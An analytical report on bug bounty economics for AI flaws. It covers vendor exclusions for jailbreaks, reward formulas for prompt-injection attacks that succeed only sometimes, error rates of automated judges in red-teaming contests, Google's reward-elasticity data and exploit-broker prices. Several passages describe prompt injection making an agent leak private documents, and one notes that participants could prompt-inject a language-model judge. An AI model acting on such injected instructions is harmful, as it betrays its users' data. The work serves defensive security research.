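
Piao and colleagues found that vendors' most common reason for excluding an AI flaw was that it had no demonstrable impact. Eight vendors gave this reason, seven said the behavior was expected, and five said it couldn't be reproduced reliably. Google argued that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session. OpenAI argued at the time that model safety problems are "not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly".

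OpenAI's argument would also rule out paying for prompt injection, which a developer can't patch directly either, yet OpenAI now pays for it. Google's argument is stronger. In an injection attack the victim is a user who did nothing wrong, whereas a person who jailbreaks a chatbot asked for the output. But the output can still harm other people if it helps someone make a weapon, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have paid for jailbreaks in that area.

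Keeping content reports out of a bounty also has a practical advantage. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) explain in *How we're securing the AI frontier* that Google's in-product feedback automatically records the model version and the context, both of which its safety teams need for retraining. A bounty report might omit them. But in-product feedback is unpaid, so a skilled participant has little reason to spend a week on a difficult problem.

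Piao and colleagues object that vendors' policies poorly match the problems the public reports. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents they linked to vendors in their sample, but only 5% of vendors accepted reports of such problems. The incidents come largely from news coverage, which probably exaggerates visible failures and misses quiet data thefts. The researchers recommend that vendors at least track content problems and share data with outsiders, but don't ask them to pay for all such problems. This seems a reasonable compromise.

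Participants often can't tell whose flaw they have found. Microsoft tells them to report flaws in OpenAI's models to OpenAI, but someone attacking Copilot sees only the finished product. Piao and colleagues suggest that a vendor either forward such reports or name the models it depends on. Forwarding seems better, because the vendor can find the source of the problem more easily than an outsider can. In early 2026, Microsoft also excluded insecurely designed agents built by users from a bounty on its workplace assistant. It can't repair every customer's design, but attackers can still exploit these agents.

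Longpre and colleagues found that scope often remained ambiguous even after a careful reading of the rules. Reporting forms ranged from 7 fields for OpenAI's bounty to 53 for one run by MITRE, a nonprofit research organization. Participants wanted short forms, but reviewers wanted details. The researchers' own system, FLARE-AI, accepts any kind of AI flaw and requires only six fields. Further questions depend on the first answers, and participants can then send the finished report to several developers and coordinating bodies. They don't have to decide in advance whether something is a vulnerability or a safety problem, but FLARE-AI doesn't oblige anybody to pay them.

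A company can also pay for content problems if it defines them narrowly. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that got the model to answer ten set questions from a clean chat without triggering moderation. A team that needed several prompts could win $10,000. People can mostly agree on whether the model answered ten particular questions, even if they would dispute whether an output is "harmful".

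### Attacks that work only sometimes

Suppose reviewers run each attack five times and accept it if it works at least three times. An attack that works 10% of the time has a 0.86% chance of passing:

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.0086

A real attacker who gets 20 tries, each with a 10% chance of success, will succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. The test would almost always reject this attack, even though it would probably work in practice.

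Five runs are too few to enforce even a 50% threshold reliably. An attack that works exactly half the time fails the test half the time, while one that works 40% of the time passes about 32% of the time. A participant whose honest report fails might reasonably resubmit it, hoping for better luck.

A better rule would measure the success rate and then ask how many tries a real attacker would get. If V is the reward for an attack that always works, p the success rate per try and n the number of tries, the company could pay:

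V × (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ)

With V set at $10,000, the rewards would be:

| Success rate per try | 1 try | 20 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $100 | $1,821 | about $10,000 |
| 10% | $1,000 | $8,784 | $10,000 |
| 50% | $5,000 | about $10,000 | $10,000 |

The company would publish the number of tries, n, for each way into the agent so that participants could calculate the reward in advance. n might be 1 for a web page that an agent visits once and 20 or more for an inbox open to strangers. With 20 tries, raising an attack's success rate from 10% to 50% adds only about $1,200 to the reward, so a participant would usually earn more by looking for a different attack than by improving the first one.

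The number of tries an attacker gets depends largely on whether anyone notices the failures. Suppose each failed try has a 5% chance of alerting someone who then stops the attacker. The 10% attack eventually succeeds with probability 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05), or 69%. If half of the failures alert someone, this falls to 18%. An agent that tells its user about suspicious text is therefore safer than the attack's success rate per try suggests, and the company could use a lower n for it.

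The formula assumes that all tries have the same independent chance of success, which may be badly wrong. An attack that always works on one inbox in ten and never works on the others has an average success rate of 10%, but 20 tries against one victim also succeed only 10% of the time, because repeating the attack on an inbox where it never works doesn't help. Reviewers should vary the inbox and the user's request, apply the formula to each situation separately, and average the results. The formula also treats one success as the whole harm, which fits an attacker who wants one company's secrets. If an attacker sends the same email to 1,000 people, the expected number of victims, n × p, measures the harm better.

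Measuring an attack's success rate takes many runs. An attack that succeeds 10% of the time has a 12% chance of failing in all 20 test runs and earning nothing. Partly for this reason, the formula with n = 20 would pay such an attack about $7,400 on average, instead of the $8,784 it would pay at the true rate. With 100 test runs, the gap would be much smaller. Those runs would cost about a dollar at the rate of roughly one cent per run estimated earlier for the Agent Red Teaming Challenge. Long tasks on expensive models would cost far more, but probably still little compared with a $10,000 reward.

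Reviewers should do these runs themselves, since a participant can try an attack a hundred times and submit recordings of only the five best. They should also use the model version that was live when the report arrived. Otherwise, if the model is updated during review, the participant could lose the reward for a flaw that put users at risk when they found it.

No company appears to use this formula. OpenAI's 50% minimum is simpler to explain and keeps out many weak reports. A company could get most of the formula's benefit by keeping a simple minimum but lowering it wherever attackers get many tries.

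### Judges and their mistakes

A human or automated judge must decide whether each run caused the harm. A program that looks for a particular tool call is cheap to run and gives the same verdict every time, but it checks only for what its author thought of. If the agent leaks the document through a shared calendar event, the program may miss it. The program may also count a matching action as a successful attack even though the user had approved it.

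A language model can judge things that such a program can't, but it can err in less predictable ways, and its verdicts depend on where the organizer sets the pass mark. Dziemian and colleagues based the Arena's pass mark on experience from earlier competitions and did not tune it on their own data. A language-model judge also reads text that the participant helped to write, so a participant could in principle use prompt injection on the judge and collect a prize without making the agent do anything harmful.

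Requiring both kinds of judge to agree, as most Arena scenarios did, removes many false successes but also rejects some real attacks. If each judge accepts 90% of real attacks and their mistakes are independent, both accept only 81%.

Even a fairly accurate judge can produce many false successes when real ones are rare. Suppose 30 of 1,000 attempts really work, and the judge accepts all of those along with 2% of the failures. It accepts about 19 failures, so 39% of the accepted attacks are false. Letting participants see the agent's response and choose what to submit helps by raising the share of submissions that are real. If 128 of 1,000 submissions are real, close to the Arena's share, the same judge accepts about 17 failures and the false share falls to 12%.

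That calculation assumes participants submit attacks they believe worked, but they may learn to submit whatever the judge accepts. If the judge wrongly accepts 1% of harmless variations, each independently, a participant who submits 100 of them has a 63% chance of having at least one accepted. The participant can then reuse the accepted variation on other models. The insulin and French-language scenarios in the Agent Red Teaming Challenge show how this can happen without bad faith, since participants could reasonably think they had won.

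Appeals to human reviewers correct only some of these errors, because participants have reason to appeal when the judge rejects a real attack but not when it wrongly accepts one. Organizers therefore also need people to check a random sample of accepted attacks, and a larger sample from participants with unusually many successes. People also disagree about borderline cases, so it would help to have two reviewers decide independently.

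The best protection is an outcome that participants can't fake with words. In the email example, the company could put a new random code in the marked document before each run and pay only if the code reaches the outside address. This won't work for every harm. A code can't show whether an agent *knowingly* overcharged a patient, because that depends on what the agent had been led to believe.

Companies usually deal with the remaining cases by reserving the right to refuse payment, as Microsoft does "at our sole discretion". This stops people from collecting on technicalities, but participants have to trust the company to use that right fairly. Paying a small fixed reward for exposing a mistake in the judge could make refusals less painful. Participants who found a mistake would have a reason to report it openly, and the organizer could correct the judge before others copied the trick.

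## Setting the size of the reward

The most detailed evidence on how participants respond to higher pay comes from Google, which more than tripled its top reward in 2024.

### What happened when Google raised its rewards

In July 2024, Google raised the maximum reward in its main bug bounty from $31,337 to $101,010. Wang and colleagues studied 957 bugs that the program received between January 2023 and December 2024, a period covering 18 months before the change and six after it. They left out bugs from special grants and events. For comparison, they used two other Google programs whose reward tables stayed the same, one for open-source software and one for abuse of Google's products.

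Google raised some rewards much more than others. For its most sensitive applications, the maximum for unrestricted access to files or a database rose from $13,337 to $75,000, while the maximum for some flaws affecting less sensitive data stayed at $13,337. Rewards for the lowest-priority applications barely changed.

After the change, the program received about 50 bugs a month, up from roughly 37 (a difference of about 13, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.9 to 22.0). In a simple comparison of the monthly averages, chance alone would rarely produce so large a difference (p = 0.007). Wang and colleagues also fitted trend lines to the months before and after the change to see whether reports jumped in July or began to grow faster. Both estimates were positive, but their p-values were about 0.09 in the first version of the study, and more robust forms of these tests in the latest version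 did not confirm an effect. Six months may have been too short for a clear result, because serious bugs can take months to find.

The elasticity for all bugs was 0.21, so doubling the average reward would go with about 21% more bugs. Wang and colleagues sorted the bugs by tier, severity and merit to see whether valuable ones responded differently. Tier describes the target, and the top tier covers systems where a flaw could have global impact. Severity describes the attack. Merit is a mark that reviewers give to exceptionally good reports, which often contain something new.

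| Type of bug | Bugs a month, before and after | Average reward paid, before and after | Elasticity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top tier | 0.33, 3.33 | $7,417, $16,626 | 7.24 (2.20 to 32.44) |
| High merit | 1.50, 5.66 | $5,064, $11,567 | 2.16 (0.70 to 9.00) |
| High or critical severity | 9.88, 15.33 | $2,292, $7,558 | 0.24 (0.08 to 0.58) |

In the first version's tests, the evidence was strongest for the top tier, where the change in the average, the jump in July and the later growth were all statistically significant. For high-severity bugs, only the change in the average was significant. The latest version lowers the high-severity elasticity from 0.26 to 0.24.

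The comparison programs help rule out some other explanations. The reports they received rose only from 14.9 to 16.5 a month, a change that could easily be due to chance. In the latest version of their paper, Wang and colleagues show that the gap between the main program and the other two widened after July 2024. They found no such widening when they repeated the analysis as if one of the other programs had raised its rewards. With only three programs, though, this is more of a plausibility check than a formal test.

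The result is harder to interpret because Google also moved its cloud products, which had accounted for about 40% of the main program's bugs, into a new program with similar rewards in October 2024. The publicity alone may have attracted people. When Wang and colleagues removed all cloud bugs from the data, the overall increase disappeared, but top-tier and high-merit bugs still rose. A large grant in December 2024 also drew some of the best participants away from ordinary bug hunting, which would make the reward look less effective than it was.

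#### Veterans and newcomers

Wang and colleagues counted anyone who had reported to the program before the change as a veteran. Veterans found fewer bugs overall afterwards, but the decline was no steeper than usual, since some always drop out. They found more top-tier and high-merit bugs, so the new rewards seem to have shifted their attention to harder and more valuable work.

Newcomers contributed a larger share of bugs than in either the previous six months or the same months of 2023. The increase came from a small group of very productive people, since the number of newcomers each month hardly changed. Most newcomers never find a bug in a product. Some of the productive ones may have come from other companies' programs, in which case part of Google's gain was a loss to those programs.

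The latest version covers the program up to September 2025. Total reports and the number of newcomers kept growing, but top-tier and high-merit bugs tapered off late in the year, perhaps because participants had already found the easier ones. The growth in newcomers may be a delayed response to the rewards, or it may be due to better AI tools, which make bug hunting easier for beginners.

### Why the top-tier elasticity is fragile

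The elasticity of 7.24, which suggests that Google could get many more top-tier bugs for a modest increase in pay, is based on only 26 bugs. Participants found six in the 18 months before the change (0.33 a month) and 20 in the six months after it (3.33 a month). If they had happened to find 12 before the change, and the average rewards had been the same, the elasticity would have been 3.2. If they had found three, it would have been 15.3.

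The confidence interval is wide for this reason, and it may still be too narrow. Wang and colleagues calculated it by repeatedly drawing random samples from the list of bugs, which treats the bugs as independent. If one person found several related bugs in the same system, the data contain less information than the same number of unrelated bugs would.

The elasticity also depends on how price is measured. Wang and colleagues divide by the change in the average reward paid, which was 124% for top-tier bugs. The posted maximum rose by 222%, and using that figure would reduce the elasticity to about 4. Neither figure is quite right, because participants choosing what to work on consider the likely reward for a particular kind of bug, and the reward table changed by different amounts for different kinds.

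The average reward paid also depends on which bugs people find. In the comparison programs it rose by 76%, from $1,783 to $3,142, although Google hadn't changed their reward tables. A similar effect may have biased the high-severity estimate. If the average reward for high-severity bugs rose partly because more of them were in important systems, the reward for the same bug rose by less than 230%, and the true elasticity is above 0.24.

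### The evidence from HackerOne

Sridhar and Ng (2021), in *Hacking for good*, estimated elasticity across many companies that use HackerOne, a platform for running bug bounties. They used more than 3,800 monthly observations of individual programs from August 2014 to January 2020. The median elasticity was between 0.1 and 0.2, which they took as a sign that money is not most participants' main motive.

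Comparing rewards with the number of reports would be misleading. Companies tend to pay more as their programs age, and older programs get fewer reports because participants have already found the easy bugs. Higher rewards could therefore coincide with fewer reports even if raising rewards attracted more. Sridhar and Ng tried to isolate the effect of rewards with instrumental variables, drawn partly from past data and partly from a database of major public breaches. But they had no measure of a program's scope, so if companies widened their scope when they raised rewards, the estimate would mix the two effects.

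They also had no measure of severity, so a company whose new rewards led people to report five serious bugs instead of ten minor ones would appear worse off after the change. Ng worked for HackerOne, which benefits commercially from the conclusion that companies with small budgets can run useful bounties, though the Google data show a similar result for bugs as a whole.

#### How all these estimates can be right

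Google's elasticity of 0.21 for all valid bugs is very close to Sridhar and Ng's range. The large elasticities appear only for unusual bugs, and people can find more of those by switching what they work on. Someone who switches from a minor Google product to a critical one adds to the top-tier count but may find no more bugs in total. Some of the new top-tier bugs may also have been no more severe than the bugs those people would have found elsewhere, which could explain why high-severity reports rose so much less than top-tier ones.

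Hard bugs may also have something like a minimum price. *Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch* (2024) models a bounty in which each searcher has a fixed chance of finding a bug, and if several find it, one of them at random gets the reward. With n searchers, a chance q of success each and a reward v, each searcher can expect to earn:

v × (1 − (1 − q)ⁿ) / n

Suppose a search takes $2,000 worth of somebody's time and has a 5% chance of success. At Google's old maximum of $31,337, a lone searcher can expect to earn $1,567, so nobody who cares only about money will try. At $101,010, up to 45 people can search before each person's expected reward falls below $2,000, and the chance that at least one of them finds the bug is about 90%. Real people differ in skill and in what their time is worth, so the number of searchers would rise more gradually with the reward. But the example shows that a larger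 reward can greatly increase the chance of finding a bug that wasn't worth looking for before, while doing very little for bugs that already were.

In *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits* (2023), three bug hunters who specialized in serious bugs said they cared about large rewards for those bugs and less about smaller rewards. Three others chose programs mainly by what they paid for low- and medium-severity bugs, because they didn't expect to find anything critical. Raising only the top reward would do little to attract the second group.

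### The cost of an extra bug

As calculated earlier, each extra high-severity bug cost Google about $17,100 if the reward caused the whole increase. Its finder received $7,558, and the other $9,550 or so went toward higher rewards for bugs that Google would have received at the old price.

The same calculation works for any increase, where ε is the elasticity:

cost per extra bug = new average reward + old average reward / ε

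A low elasticity makes each extra bug more expensive. Across the confidence interval for the elasticity of high-severity bug reports, an extra bug would cost between about $11,500 and $36,200 if average rewards stayed at their measured values. If the reward caused only half the rise in reports, each extra bug cost about $32,000. These figures exclude the time Google's staff spent reviewing reports.

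By the same formula, an extra top-tier bug cost about $17,600, nearly the same as an extra high-severity bug, even though the elasticity was 30 times as large. Google had been receiving so few top-tier bugs that paying more for those added very little, and almost all of the $17,600 was the new reward itself. An extra high-merit bug cost about $13,900. The three categories overlap, so neither the costs nor the extra bugs should be added together. But a flaw in a critical system is presumably worth more to Google than the average high-severity bug, so if it costs about the same, it makes sense to concentrate increases on critical systems.

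The average cost of finding a flaw through a bounty can be much lower than the cost of finding one more. Sridhar and Ng cite an analysis of public programs on the platforms HackerOne and Bugcrowd, in which the average program cost $85,000 a year and found 156 distinct flaws, or about $545 each. That figure excludes platform fees and the cost of reviewing reports. If such a program doubled its rewards and had an elasticity of 0.15, each additional flaw would cost about $4,700. That might still be a good price, but a company that budgeted $545 for each additional flaw would have set aside far too little.

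### A model of the best reward

To choose a reward, a company also needs to know what a report is worth. *Merchants of vulnerabilities* (Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang, 2024) models the problem as a race between participants and attackers to find the same severe bugs. A participant who finds a bug first gets the reward and some reputational benefit, while an attacker who finds it first exploits it and harms the company. The company sets the reward in advance, and participants and attackers then decide how hard to search.

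The model assumes that only the first to find a bug gains anything, and that the cost of searching rises with the square of effort, so doubling the effort quadruples the cost. It also assumes that the company finds and repairs a bug once an attacker has used it. The company maximizes its own profit, so harm to users counts only to the extent that the company bears it.

Oyama, Kamba and Ota (2026), in *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era*, restate a version of the model in which each person's chance of winning depends on their effort relative to their rivals'. This version becomes quite simple if there are many participants and equally many attackers, all with the same search costs. Let p be the reward, r the value of the reputation gained, W the attacker's gain from the bug, and D the company's loss if an attacker finds it first. Each person's effort is then proportional to what they stand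 to win, so participants get there first with probability:

S = (p + r) / (p + r + W)

For each bug, the company expects to lose (1 − S) × D to attackers and pay S × p in rewards. The reward that minimizes the total is:

p = √(W × (W + D + r)) − W − r

This is a simpler, special case of the general solutions that Gal-Or and colleagues derive. The best reward rises with the company's potential loss and with the attacker's gain, but in this special case it never exceeds half the potential loss, however much attackers stand to gain. The reward falls as the value of reputation rises, because the company then needs less money to get the same effort.

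#### Applying it to an agent

Suppose an injected email can make an assistant send private documents to a stranger. In this example, which uses invented numbers, the company would lose $200,000 if attackers found the flaw first, an attacker would gain $20,000, and the reputation from a valid report is worth $2,000 to a participant. The formula gives a reward of about $44,600. Participants would then find the flaw first 70% of the time, and the company's expected cost would be about $91,000. With no reward, participants would find it first only 9% of the time, and the expected cost would be about $182,000.

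This assumes that a report removes the flaw, which is seldom true for agents. Let f be the share of the $200,000 loss that a report really prevents. In the formula, D then becomes f × D, and the best rewards are:

| Attacker's gain | Report prevents all the loss | Report prevents 25% | Report prevents 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | $16,200 | $6,400 | $2,900 |
| $20,000 | $44,600 | $15,900 | $7,000 |
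| $100,000 | $71,800 | $21,300 | $8,500 |

If a report prevents only a small part of the loss, the reward depends little on the attacker's gain and mostly on how much the company can do with the report. Nobody appears to have measured f for agent flaws, but it probably varies a great deal. A report that leads the company to remove a dangerous permission might prevent nearly all the loss, while one that only rewords a known trick might prevent almost none. So the company should pay much more for the first kind, even if both attacks cause the same harm when reviewers run them.

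Transfer, by contrast, can justify a larger reward. Suppose the attack works on the agents of five companies, each of which would lose $200,000, and an attacker could gain $100,000 from all of them together. A company that considers only its own loss would offer about $71,800 for a report that fully prevents the attack. If the five companies shared the report and funded the reward jointly, the best reward would be about $230,000, or $46,000 each. Each company would pay less than it would have offered alone, and participants would be offered over three times as much for finding the attack.

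#### Where the model may go wrong

In this version of the model, somebody always finds the bug, and the reward only affects who finds it first. This may be roughly true of a popular browser that attackers study constantly. It is less plausible for an obscure internal agent, where a large reward could pay someone to discover a flaw that attackers would never have noticed. On the other hand, an attack that quietly copies documents may keep working for months after the first theft, which would make the company's loss larger than the model assumes.

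The number of participants is also fixed, which limits how strongly they can respond to a higher reward. In the simple version, with a steady supply of bugs, the elasticity is always below one. That is consistent with the estimate for Google's high-severity bugs, but not with the estimates of 7.24 for top-tier bugs and 2.16 for high-merit bugs. In Oyama and colleagues' model, people join until the expected payoff no longer covers the cost of taking part, so a higher reward can bring in more people as well as more effort from each.

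They also include the cost of reviewing reports, which they assume grows with participants' total effort. Some of that effort produces wrong or worthless reports, so review costs give the company a reason to offer a smaller reward. In an invitation-only program, the company can instead choose how many people to admit. Gal-Or and colleagues find that it should invite fewer experts than the number of attackers it expects, but should invite more as that number rises.

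The model is more useful for working out which facts matter than for calculating an exact reward. A company could use past incidents to estimate its own loss, at least roughly. Estimating what attackers would gain is harder, and exploit brokers' prices may help only for some kinds of flaw.

### What AI companies offer

OpenAI's security bounty opened in April 2023 with a top reward of $20,000. The average payout around that time was $1,287.50 (Pringle, 2023, *OpenAI will pay you to join its ‘bug bounty program’*), about 6% of the maximum. In March 2025, the company raised the maximum to $100,000 (SecurityWeek, *OpenAI Offering $100K Bounties for Critical Vulnerabilities*).

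OpenAI's November 2026 increase changed ordinary rewards more than the top one. Pogorelec reports that the midpoints of the reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average. A critical flaw in a core product, such as ChatGPT or the coding agent Codex, can now earn a base reward of up to $30,000. The maximum base reward for an exceptional critical flaw is still $100,000, and participants can reach the advertised $172,000 only with bonuses, which include a multiplier for high-quality reports and a five-level loyalty bonus. OpenAI also plans short campaigns that pay extra for testing new features.

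OpenAI applied the new ranges to reports still awaiting a reward, and it promised to make up the difference on rewards from the previous 30 days. If participants expect the same treatment in future, they have less reason to hold back a report when they think an increase is coming, though the extra money can't have encouraged anyone to find the bugs already reported.

These amounts don't apply to hijacked agents, which come under the separate safety program. Its top reward was $7,500 at launch. The security program's maximum was then $100,000, as Quinn notes on the technology site DIGIT. It's unclear whether the safety maximum has risen since.

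| Program | Highest posted reward |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, security, from November 2026 | $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses |
| OpenAI, safety, at launch in March 2026 | $7,500 |
| Google, main bounty, from July 2024 | $101,010 |
| Google, AI bounty, at launch | $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses |

Both companies thus launched their programs for AI flaws with much lower rewards than they offered for the worst conventional flaws, possibly because a conventional flaw may expose every customer at once, while an email containing a prompt injection usually reaches one victim at a time. A low f would also justify a lower reward. But the gap can give researchers a reason to look for conventional flaws instead. In the earlier example, where a search costs $2,000, a $7,500 reward is worth pursuing only for someone with at least a 27% chance of success, while a $100,000 reward requires only a 2% chance.

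A top reward also shows little about what participants receive. *URGENT* (Uzonyi, 2026) describes a report to OpenAI that ChatGPT was apparently leaking other users' private information. The platform gave the report its highest priority rating, and it earned $2,000. This is one participant's own account from before the November increase, so it can't show what a typical serious report earns. To judge whether a program pays well, participants would need the median reward for each kind of flaw and the share of valid reports that earn anything.

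### Whether higher pay brings more reports of agent flaws

There appears to be no published estimate of how reports of agent flaws vary with the size of the reward. Comparing the competitions can't provide one, because they differed in scenarios, models and rules as well as prizes.

In 2025 Google added AI products to its bounty program for abuse, one of the two comparison programs. High-merit reports to that program increased, and most of the additional reports were about the new AI products. This suggests that people were ready to do good work on AI flaws once Google put those products in scope, but it doesn't show whether a higher reward would have attracted more of them.

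Suppose OpenAI's participants respond to its recent increase as Google's did, with an elasticity of 0.24, and the average reward it pays also quadruples. Reports would then rise by 72%, total spending would be almost seven times as high, and each extra report would cost about eight times the old average reward. With an elasticity of 1, reports would quadruple and each extra one would cost five times the old average. The agent programs might well see a larger response than Google did if they attract many more amateurs. However, many of the extra reports could be variations on known attacks, which would raise the measured elasticity even though the company would learn little from them.

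Comparing reports from before and after November would give OpenAI only unreliable evidence about the effect of the new rewards, because AI tools are changing so quickly. These tools make flaws easier to find and write up, so the number of reports might have risen even without the new rewards. OpenAI's own engineers also use its models to find flaws, which may leave fewer for outsiders.

The planned campaigns offer a better opportunity because OpenAI could choose at random which new features get extra money first, and compare them with similar features that get it a few weeks later. It would need to count distinct flaws instead of reports, and check whether participants had just moved from one feature to another. Even a few dozen features might be enough to tell a very weak response from a strong one. If the average reward rose from $2,000 to $4,000, each additional flaw would cost $14,000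 at an elasticity of 0.2 and $5,000 at an elasticity of 2.

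## What exploit sales say about price

Exploit brokers have advertised up to $20 million for a working attack on a phone, roughly 200 times the top base reward in the Google and OpenAI bounties just described. Brokers buy a different product on stricter terms, and outsiders don't know how often brokers pay the advertised price, so the bounties aren't necessarily 200 times too low.

### How brokers buy

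*What Is a Bug Worth?* (Ellis, 2026) defines an exploit's value as what a particular buyer can expect to gain from lasting access to a target, minus costs such as finding the flaw, keeping the attack working, and the risk of rediscovery. Ellis says government buyers pay the most but require exclusive rights, expect the seller to maintain the exploit, and take the longest to buy.

Exclusivity is hard to enforce because the seller still knows about the flaw after selling it. Miller (2007), in *The Legitimate Vulnerability Market*, notes that a contract can require a refund if the seller publishes the flaw. But the buyer would struggle to prove that the seller had also sold it to someone else or reported it to the software's maker under another name.

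Testing the exploit before the sale is also awkward. If the seller hands it over first, the buyer can keep it and refuse to pay. If the seller demonstrates it on their own computer, the buyer can't tell whether the seller has rigged it. Miller suggests that the two sides meet. The buyer would install the software from their own disks on the seller's hardware, and the seller would run the attack and take the hardware home. This is slow and expensive, and the seller could still cheat by doctoring the hardware.

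Miller's own sale shows how much a price can change before a sale closes. In 2006 he offered US government buyers an exploit for a common Linux program. One organization offered $10,000. Another agreed to pay $80,000 if the exploit worked on a particular version of Linux, which it did not yet do. Miller handed it over, and two weeks later the buyer was still testing it. He then settled for $50,000 with no conditions, and the friend who had found the buyer was due 10%. In 2007 he was helping an acquaintance sell a PowerPoint flaw. They had agreed on $12,000 with a security company when they learned, 24 days after the flaw's discovery, that Microsoft had patched it.

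Buyers can protect themselves against such losses by paying in stages. For example, a broker might agree to pay $500,000, with half on acceptance and the rest in five equal monthly payments that stop if the software's maker fixes the flaw. With a 10% chance of a fix each month, the seller would receive about $434,000 on average.

### Advertised and paid prices

A zero-day exploit uses a flaw for which no patch exists. The newest price lists with reported figures date from 2024 and 2025. *New zero-day startup offers $20 million for tools* gives much of the price history, and Paganini (2019) reports Zerodium's prices from September 2019.

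| Broker | Date | Highest advertised prices |
|---|---|---|
| Zerodium | 2015 | $1 million for iPhone |
| Crowdfense | 2019 | $3 million for Android or iPhone |
| Zerodium | September 2019 | $2.5 million for Android, $2 million for iPhone |
| Operation Zero | 2023 | $20 million for phones |
| Crowdfense | 2024 | $7 million for iPhone, $5 million for Android |
| Advanced Security Solutions | 2025 | $20 million for any smartphone |

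Crowdfense's 2024 price list was part of a $30 million program (SecurityWeek, *Company Offering $30 Million for Android, iOS, Browser Zero-Day Exploits*). The list offered $3 million to $5 million for attacks on WhatsApp and iMessage, and up to $3.5 million for attacks on Safari (SC Media, *Crowdfense expands exploit acquisition program*).

All of these are advertised prices. Ellis classes brokers' prices as "reported" and the prices governments pay directly as only "inferred". The lists could overstate or understate what brokers pay. A broker gets publicity from offering $20 million and pays nothing if nobody delivers. But Operation Zero's chief executive, Sergey Zelenyuk, said that Zerodium and Crowdfense were probably paying more than their outdated public lists suggested (SecurityWeek repeated the comment from TechCrunch). Sellers have long faced this uncertainty. From the estimates he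 could collect in 2007, Miller concluded that a fair price for an Internet Explorer flaw might be anywhere from $5,000 to $250,000.

### Price as a measure of security

If prices were public and reliable, they could show how secure a product is. The computer scientist Stuart Schechter proposed that a company offer a reward for any new flaw and raise it until somebody claims it. If nobody will sell a working attack for $20,000, breaking the product presumably costs more than that. *Bug Auctions* (Ozment, 2004) recast the proposal as an auction in which the price rises until a seller accepts.

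In Ozment's example, the reward starts at $250 and rises by $1 an hour. (He writes "$1/day", but his sums use the hourly rate.) After 32 days without a claim, it reaches $1,018, and the company advertises that figure. When somebody reports a flaw, the company pays the reward, fixes the flaw and resets the reward to $250. The company can also offer $100 for a flaw in a rival's product. If somebody accepts, the rival's product costs at most $100 to break, compared with at least $250 for the company's own.

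This works only if there are enough sellers. A reward may go unclaimed because the product is secure or because hardly anybody looked. If an attack exists and each searcher has a 20% chance of finding it, five searchers will all miss it 33% of the time, while 50 searchers will almost never all miss it.

Competition also affects the price at which people sell. Suppose the reward rises by $100 a day and a participant already has an attack. Waiting another day gains $100 but risks losing the whole reward to somebody else with the same attack. If that risk is 1% a day, it pays to wait until the reward reaches $10,000, but if it is 5%, it pays to wait only until $2,000. The same attack on the same product could therefore sell at two different prices and suggest two different levels of security. Ozment proposes a discount on the reporting fee for people who register in advance, which would help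 the company estimate how many are looking. The company should publish that estimate along with the price.

Buyers must also be able to check what they are buying. Ozment relies on a trusted third party to check and grade each report and pay the seller, and he requires every report to include a program that demonstrates the flaw. An attack on an agent may work only some of the time, so if no one claims a $20,000 reward for attacks that work half the time, the buyer learns little about attacks that work 10% of the time.

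Sellers must not collude, for example by agreeing to hold back their reports until the price rises. Ozment's main defense is to keep the exact number of participants secret, so that no group can be sure it controls the supply. Collusion between an outside participant and an employee who plants flaws is harder to prevent. The company could also cheat by having an accomplice report a planted flaw whenever the reward becomes uncomfortably large.

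Finally, participants need to know what demand to expect. Learning a product takes time, and few people will invest it if the company might end the auction next week. Ozment recommends that the company commit to a minimum period or total payout and place the money with the third party. He estimates the total cost as:

r × t + v × R₀

Here r is the rate at which the reward rises, t the length of the program, v the number of flaws reported and R₀ the starting reward. If the reward rises by $100 a day for a year, with 20 reported flaws and a starting reward of $5,000, the bill would be $136,500.

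The company can't control demand from other buyers, however. If a broker offers $5 million for an iPhone exploit, an unclaimed $100,000 reward from the maker might mean only that people are selling elsewhere. Brokers' own prices also depend on demand. *New zero-day startup offers $20 million for tools* attributes their rise partly to higher demand and partly to devices that are harder to break, and the prices alone don't show how much each contributed. They are more informative for comparing products that the same customers want equally.

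The auction is also harder to apply to agents, because it depends on each payment leading to a repair. If reworded attacks counted as new flaws, v would have almost no limit. At $1,000 each, the 8,648 successes in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena would have cost $8.6 million in three weeks. It would be more practical to run one auction per model version and end it at the first claim. That would give a single price for each version, but a noisy one, because one lucky amateur could make a strong model look weak.

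### Other kinds of market

Some firms buy information about flaws so they can warn paying subscribers. In a passage on the website Financial Cryptography (2006), Rainer Böhme, an economist of information security, put the price of an annual subscription at more than ten times the reward for a single report. Karthik Kannan and Rahul Telang objected in 2005 that such firms have an incentive to let information leak, because companies without a subscription are in more danger, and have more reason to buy one, when attackers learn of a flaw. Gal-Or and colleagues summarize the result as showing that society can be worse off with such firms than with a nonprofit public body that coordinates reports. The objection would apply equally to a security firm that bought attacks on AI agents and sold filters against them.

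Böhme compared five market forms: challenges that offer a prize for breaking a product, auctions, brokers, insurance, and exploit derivatives, which are tradable contracts that pay out if a security event occurs. He favored derivatives and insurance. TaoSecurity's *Excerpts from Ross Anderson / Tyler Moore Paper* (2007) briefly describes his case for derivatives. If a contract pays $100 when someone publishes a serious flaw in a product by the end of the year, and it trades at $30, traders collectively put the chance of that happening at about 30%. Traders can see the price every day, even if nobody reports a flaw.

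Miller points out that a researcher could buy many such contracts and then publish a flaw, and so be rewarded for the discovery without having to find a trustworthy buyer. But if a well-known researcher bought them, other traders would copy the purchase and push up the price. The market would also need far more traders than it is likely to attract. For an agent, a contract on whether anybody will find a working attack would trade close to $100, and its price would provide almost no information. A contract on whether the attack success rate in a named competition will exceed 2% would be more useful, though participants could profit by betting on the result and holding back their attacks.

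Open auctions run by sellers have a poor record. In 2005 somebody listed a Microsoft Excel flaw on eBay, and bidding had reached about $1,200 when the listing was removed. In July 2007 a Swiss company opened WabiSabiLabi, an auction site for such flaws. Vaas (2007) reported in *Bug Brokers* that researchers and brokers liked the idea of a fair market price but complained that they didn't know who was running the site.

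### What criminals pay

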